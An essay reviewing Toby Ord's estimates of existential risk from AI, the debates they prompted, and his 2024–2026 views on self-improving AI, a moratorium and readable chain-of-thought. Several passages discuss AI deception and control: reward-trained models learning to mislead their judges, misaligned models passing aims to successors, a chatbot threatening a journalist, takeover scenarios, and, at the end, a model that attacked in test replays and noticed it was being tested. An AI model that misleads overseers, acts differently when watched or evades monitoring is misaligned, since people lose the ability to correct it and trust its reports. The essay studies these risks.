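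A commenter on Aird's post raised a related objection to Ord's numbers. If engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers each had a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, smaller versions that killed perhaps a tenth of humanity should be much more common, and nobody has seen them. One reply is that the technologies are mostly still to come, so there has been no time for small disasters. Some dangers may also have no small version, since an AI system able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone. Other readers pointed out that this assumes an AI takeover, and that accidents or misuse of AI could do limited damage first.

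The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah was closer to Ord. He put the risk from misaligned AI at 1 in 10 if people focused on the long-term future did nothing about it, and at 1 in 20 on the assumption that their work halved the risk. Shah's estimate didn't account for the chance that AGI fails to arrive this century, so he compared it with Ord's one in five, which assumes that AGI arrives, rather than with Ord's one in ten. He considered the fourfold difference small given how uncertain both numbers were, and called his 1 in 20 "very made up".

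Shah was more optimistic because he expected many people with different perspectives to weigh in on a decision as important as building powerful AI, and to be fairly cautious overall. Ord worried that the developers with the lowest estimates of the danger would go ahead regardless. Shah also said he had become pessimistic about cases where AI capabilities jump suddenly, and that this should perhaps add 4 percentage points to his estimate, bringing it to about 9 percent, roughly half of Ord's one in five. He guessed that the median at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, might be around 50 percent. Ord was more worried than many of his colleagues, but not at the extreme.

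### Forecasters and surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare opinions more systematically. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts on AI, other major risks or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and updated their forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

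These numbers are not directly comparable with Ord's. The forecasters were predicting extinction, while Ord's one in ten also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. His period also runs about twenty years longer. Leaving aside the difference in dates, the experts' 3 percent would fit Ord's estimate if about three in ten of his AI catastrophes killed everyone, which is plausible. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent would fit only if fewer than one in 25 did. Ord said that a badly misaligned AI might keep humans alive, but he probably didn't mean that extinction would be that rare, so the superforecasters seem to have really disagreed with him.

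It is unclear how much the superforecasters' view should count, because they earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record on extinction. They also underestimated how fast AI would progress. When the institute checked early results in 2025, it reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens any case for low risk that depends on AI advancing slowly, though it doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, since fast progress could still go well.

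A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts is a closer match in subject. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Their median answer was 5 percent, which is half of Ord's estimate for a similar outcome over the same period and within his factor of three.

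### Is this century so unusual?

Even readers who accept Ord's numbers can question what follows from them. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement with Ord, did this in his 2019 *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He calls one period more influential than another if an altruist who cares about the long-term future would rather give resources to someone doing direct work in the first period than in the second. A period's influence therefore depends on what people know as well as on how much is at stake, so a pivotal century in which nobody understood the consequences of their actions would not be very influential.

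MacAskill started with a prior, the credence someone should have before looking at specific evidence. If civilisation has a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, its expected future is at least a million centuries. If each century were equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that ours is would be one in a million. He raised this to 1 in 100,000 by assuming that the most influential century falls in the first tenth of civilisation's history.

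Raising such a low prior to a credence of 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear if this century were the most influential than if it weren't. MacAskill thought informal arguments about future technology were nowhere near that strong. People at the birth of Christianity, during the Reformation or in the world wars might also have had good reasons to think their own time was decisive. If one century in a hundred looks decisive when it isn't, looking decisive raises the credence by a factor of only 100, to 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's own final range was 0.1 to 1 percent.

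He also argued that influence has grown because knowledge has grown. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to pass resources on to people today, who know about expected value and the risks from AI. By the same reasoning, people today should perhaps save their resources for successors who know more.

In the March 2020 session, Ord put the chance that humanity is living at a "hinge of history" at about three-quarters, which is at least 75 times another estimate. Differing definitions explain part of the gap, because Ord meant the Precipice, which could last several centuries, and was not asking when a donation would do the most good. But they can't explain a gap that large.

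In his reply in the comments, Ord mainly objected to the prior. He thought it was a mistake to spread the chance of being the decisive century evenly over a vast future, and that the prior should instead be lower for later centuries. If humanity goes extinct or permanently locks in its values in one century, no later century can be decisive, so earlier centuries are more likely candidates.

MacAskill said that he didn't know the right prior and that it could change the answer "by an awful lot". With his factor of 100, a prior of 1 in 1,000 would give a credence of about 9 percent, and a prior of 1 in 100 would give about 50 percent. Ord seems to have the better argument, though it is hard to say how quickly the prior should fall. MacAskill may have since moved toward Ord's view. About five years later, 80,000 Hours titled part of an interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines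 and hinge of history".

The disagreement was smaller in practice than in numbers. MacAskill thought it plausible that people should put significant resources into reducing existential risk even if they gave the view only a 0.1 percent chance of being true, because the stakes would be so high if it were.

### Why high risk might make prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that existential risk is high, and argues that reducing it is then worth much less than people assume. A simple calculation shows how this counterintuitive result arises.

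If the risk is one in six in every century, forever, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would be an enormous achievement, but it would raise the average only to six, because the next century would be just as dangerous. If the risk is only 1 in 1,000 per century, removing this century's risk also adds one century on average, but that takes a cut of only 0.1 percentage points. The same cut in the high-risk world would add 0.006 centuries, or about seven months, so each percentage point of risk reduction adds about 170 times less time there.

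Removing this century's risk adds far more to humanity's expected future if the danger is temporary. Suppose humanity faces a one in six risk this century and, if it survives, a risk of one in a million per century afterwards. It can then expect about 833,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to a million, a gain of about 167,000 centuries instead of one. If the high risk lasted for five centuries before falling to one in a million, removing this century's risk would still add about 80,000 centuries. How far the risk eventually falls matters much more than how soon. If it fell only to 1 in 100 after this century and stayed there, removing this century's risk would add about 17 centuries.

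Ord's argument needs existential security, a state in which risk is low and stays low, so he can answer Thorstad only if humanity is likely enough to reach it. Thorstad thinks the evidence is poor for what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will soon be very low. For this to be true, risk, which has recently risen and is still rising, would have to drop soon to almost nothing and stay there for ever. He says that without specific reasons to expect this, people probably wouldn't give it even a one in a million chance.

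Ord's main reason is that the present level of risk is unsustainable, so humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. This shows that any very long future must include a large fall in risk, but not that such a future is likely, because humanity could destroy itself instead. To argue that it is likely, Ord relies on his judgement that humanity could build the necessary institutions and faces no major obstacle. That seems plausible for some risks, such as asteroids, but it is harder to be confident about technologies not yet invented, especially since the risk has to stay low for thousands of centuries.

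However, Ord doesn't need to be confident that humanity will reach lasting security. If there were only a 1 percent chance of reaching it after this century, and the risk otherwise stayed at one in six, removing this century's risk would still add nearly 1,700 centuries on average. If the chance were one in a million, the possibility of security would add only about 17 years, and Thorstad would be right. The dispute is about which of these chances is closer to the truth, and one in a million looks far too pessimistic once people are deliberately trying to reduce the risk.

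## What Ord has said about AI risk since, from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Ord gave a talk called *The Precipice Revisited* at an EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. He saw both good and bad signs for pandemic risk. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, but scientists had developed vaccines within a year, and AI might soon help more people make dangerous pathogens.

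He called the picture for AI mixed too, and gave no new probabilities. He said that none of his 2020 figures had moved very far, but those were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten. His estimate for AI could still have changed substantially, since 5 percent and 20 percent would both round to one in ten. He doesn't seem to have published a new figure since then, so it is unclear whether one in ten is still his estimate.

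### From game players to language models

When Ord wrote the book, the leading work on AGI used reinforcement learning to train agents that played games, such as AlphaGo. These agents learned to beat an opponent whatever the opponent did, and they knew nothing about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Ord said that a language model isn't inherently an agent, so the takeover scenario in his book no longer directly applied. He expected people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents, but he thought they didn't have to. Labs might first build an AGI that wasn't an agent and use it for safety research, or governments might ban advanced agents and keep the benefits of other systems.

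Language models also changed his view of what makes alignment hard. In 2020 he worried that nobody knew how to get human values into a machine. By 2024 the models had been trained on something like a trillion words, including novels full of people judging each other's behaviour. He thought they now had plenty of information about ethics, and that the challenge was "making them care".

Ord said the race between companies had made things worse. In 2023 Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google in search, and released a chatbot that threatened some users, including a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Google responded by merging its two AI labs and putting their models straight into products. Ord feared that these large companies understood the dangers less well than the labs did, and would make it harder for a lab to stop if its systems became too dangerous.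 But he was encouraged by how quickly governments had become interested. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each launched an AI safety institute.

Training on human writing pulls a model rapidly towards human ability, but it might not take the model beyond that level. Developers would then need a new kind of training, and Ord also tentatively predicted that progress might slow down when they switched to it.

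The new training came later that year, but progress sped up. Developers gave language models problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, a pseudonymous AI commentator points out that the most capable AI models began improving about twice as fast around the time models trained this way, called "reasoning models", appeared.

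The return of reinforcement learning also makes language models less reassuring than they seemed in early 2024. Ord's original argument about self-preservation and deception concerned systems that learn by pursuing reward, and the leading models now learn partly that way. They still differ from AlphaGo, because they start out knowing a great deal about human values and usually write out their reasoning in English. But a system rewarded for success can learn to mislead whoever judges it, even if it knows a lot about ethics.

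In May 2025 Ord talked to 80,000 Hours about how much computing these advances took. He said that halving a model's errors by scaling it up required about a million times as much computing. Reasoning models can also use far more computing on each question. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. Ord expected rising costs to end the period in which everyone had access to the same AI. He saw some "snake oil" in the industry, but thought this might still be a transformative moment in history.

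The o3 example no longer reflects what AI can do. The puzzle came from a test called ARC-AGI. On a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent.

### Self-improving AI and the date of 2038

Ord gave his most detailed recent account of his views in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, on 2 July 2026. Wiblin asked him whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, would lead to an intelligence explosion, a massive and accelerating rise in AI ability. Ord said no, then explained that he thought it unlikely but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI.

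His main reason was that programming is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide what to work on, and progress occasionally depends on a really original idea, such as building networks of simple connected units instead of writing down rules of logic. Ord thought the whole field might produce an idea like that once a decade, and he saw little evidence that AI could supply them. If powerful AI requires another one, even instantaneous programming might not bring it much closer. But he thought runaway self-improvement could be quite likely if all that's needed is small improvements and more computing.

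He considered the current form of self-improvement somewhat safer than the one people worried about 15 years earlier. In that older picture, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a program would rewrite its own code perhaps a thousand times in a day, and nobody would have a chance to correct it. Today thousands of researchers work alongside the AI and can notice when something goes wrong.

But Ord still saw several dangers. AI could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. A misaligned model could pass its aims on to the models it helped to build. Society could miss the smaller accidents that normally teach people how to handle a technology. If five years of progress happened in one year, a lab a year ahead of its rival could end up five years ahead, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

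Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines this as AI that is capable of taking over the world and has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gave it about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years. His 80 percent interval ran from about three years to more than 100.

This is a large change from 2020, when he gave AGI about a 50 percent chance of arriving within a century. If he now thinks transformative AI has about a 90 percent chance of arriving within 100 years, and still thinks humanity would have a one in five chance of losing control, the risk would be about 18 percent instead of 10 percent. Ord has not published this calculation, and he may have revised the one in five figure. But earlier dates raise the risk, so he would have to be more optimistic about control than he was in 2020 to keep his estimate at one in ten.

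In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that AI timelines should span a wide range of dates. In Forethought's edition, he cites one expert who thought AI would "almost certainly" amount to a country of highly intelligent people by 2030, and another whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

In the interview he added that AI keeps passing tests that people once thought would be the last hurdle, and that nobody knows how many remain. He also expected computing to grow more slowly from around 2030, because some of the recent growth came from switching existing chip production to AI. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, whereas an AI learning to run a café this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

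Even a superintelligent system might lack experience. Ord compared it to a brilliant graduate who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still couldn't run Apple. He guessed that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

### Evidence of faster progress

Some of Ord's doubts have looked weaker since November. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually deep access to Anthropic and used the company's internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a range of about 1.3 to 3 times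 for the speed-up. He adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

This is evidence against Ord's view that faster programming might not change the timelines much. It also avoids his objection to estimates based on hours saved, which was that people learn less when AI does a task for them and that AI doesn't speed up the thinking they do on walks or in their sleep. METR was estimating how fast the models improved, so any such losses should already have slowed the progress it measured.

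However, Ord expected AI to do best on well-specified tasks. The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose research directions, and a year of fast progress can't show that the field will never need another major idea. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This is plausible from the public data, but METR saw internal evidence and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

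Tom Davidson, a researcher whose work Ord had praised in July, takes a middle position. In the interview, Ord said Davidson thought the most likely outcome was about five years' progress in one year, followed by a plateau. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson says the evidence strongly favours shorter timelines but only moderately raises the chance of an explosion. AI has already produced a large speed-up without running short of computing for experiments, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

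Other forecasters reacted more strongly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, says that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ord had cited the AI Futures Project in July because even Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster of early dates, gave a wide range. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect AI to surpass the best teams of human AI researchers in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

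These forecasts are not directly comparable with Ord's date of 2038. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas Ord includes the chance that people decide not to build the technology. Transformative AI as he defines it could also come some time after AI takes over AI research. Even so, METR's finding should probably move his date earlier. He seems to have made no public forecast since the report came out.

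### Mathematics and original ideas

In July, Ord discussed an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that a square grid is essentially the best way to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The model found a slightly better arrangement using ideas from an area of mathematics nobody had connected with the problem. Ord was impressed, but told 80,000 Hours that few people had tried to disprove the conjecture because most believed it.

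Still, he thought it stood out from earlier AI results, because mathematicians had spent serious time on the problem and could now carry ideas from one area into the other. He also called it a bit shallow in one way, since someone who happened to have studied both areas might have thought of combining them.

Ord allowed that AI might make proving theorems routine, but said that people would then notice harder skills. One is choosing which questions are worth asking. He calculated that a machine going through every possible mathematical statement, settling one every microsecond, would not reach the unit distance conjecture before the stars burned out. Another is inventing a whole field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. The unit distance result doesn't settle whether AI can do either, because Erdős had already posed the problem. But the result did find an unexpected link between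 two areas, which is some evidence that AI can supply original ideas. Ord had doubted that it could, and this was one of his reasons for thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely.

He also hoped that automated proofs would free mathematicians for more creative work, much as calculators had freed them from arithmetic. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is less hopeful. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after winning a Fields Medal. Tsimerman was very worried about AI and also saw little future for the kind of research he liked doing.

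### A moratorium on superintelligence

In 2020 Ord didn't argue for slower progress, because he thought other countries would get ahead of any that slowed down. He now supports a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and later a call for a ban on superintelligence. He has also discussed the lessons of past scientific moratoria with Forethought, a research organisation.

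Ord told 80,000 Hours that he prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause suggests that development will resume after a set time. He would keep the ban in place until people had good reason to lift it, and he thought at least half of the world's population should want superintelligence before anyone built it. He pointed out that even a 1 percent chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He didn't know exactly where to set the limit, but governments could ban systems above a certain level of ability, restrict how fast ability rises each year, or cap the computing that companies use to automate AI research.

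His case for an agreement between the United States and China relies on both governments becoming frightened. He compared this to the start of COVID-19, when following the data closely put him only about two weeks ahead of everyone else. He expects that if AI improves gradually, the danger will become just as obvious, and people who don't want their children to die will be willing to do things that now seem extreme. He also thinks racing for superintelligence to disarm a rival would be a mistake, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to threaten war before that happened.

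Wiblin objected that American negotiators have little trust in China, and that military officials tend to want a dangerous technology before anyone else gets it. Ord replied that the negotiators had never dealt with anything remotely as important. He also thought people had given up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the superpowers cut bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's aircraft could see them. In the same way, the United States and China could each bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test them and destroy them.

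That would prove that both sides had given something up, but it would not rule out secret stockpiles. It could be a useful first step, but a ban would still need a way to find hidden computing. Chips could also pile up during a moratorium and cause a sudden jump when it ended. Ord suggested restricting the machines that make the most advanced chips, which may all come from one company, ASML.

The bigger difficulty is that Ord's argument depends on gradual progress. He has said that recursive self-improvement could take AI from impressive to all-powerful before most people noticed. METR's finding makes such a rapid jump more likely, which strengthens the case for a moratorium but may leave less time to agree on one.

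### Keeping AI reasoning readable

Ord also wants to stop a narrower kind of research, which would make AI models more capable by making their reasoning unreadable. Today's leading models write out a "chain of thought" in readable English before they answer. He called this "manna from heaven" for safety, because hardly anyone had expected it 10 or 20 years ago. He told 80,000 Hours that finding a way to make models more capable by giving it up might be the worst piece of research anyone had ever done. Companies might abandon readable reasoning just to halve their computing costs, although other improvements bring savings of that size every few months.

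He thought a norm against this was already forming and that labs could strengthen it with an agreement, perhaps one that allowed a company to respond if a competitor broke the rule first. He admitted that compliance might be hard to check, but argued that norms can work without much checking. His example was human cloning, which people mostly avoid because they think it is wrong. The comparison is encouraging, but companies would have a much stronger financial reason to make AI reasoning more efficient than to clone people.

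Readable reasoning doesn't guarantee honesty. Ord said that models learn to give answers people find convincing, and that training them to avoid detectable mistakes might make their mistakes harder to detect. A model once told him that the Moon's gravity would be stronger than the Earth's at five times the Moon's distance. He caught that error, but a colleague pointed out that he was probably missing others.

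Hidden errors would matter most if AI systems were building their own successors. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know whether a lab's safety team could tell if a misaligned model was making its successor misaligned too. Wiblin suggested that the team could use other AI tools to inspect the work, and Ord didn't rule out that this would work.

This closely fits Ord's 2024 distinction. The model seems to have known the attack was wrong, but this didn't reliably stop it. The test doesn't show that the model wanted power, and because safeguards were missing, the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. The attack was also the kind of limited failure Ord hopes people will learn from before AI becomes more dangerous. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement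 may not carry over to real situations.
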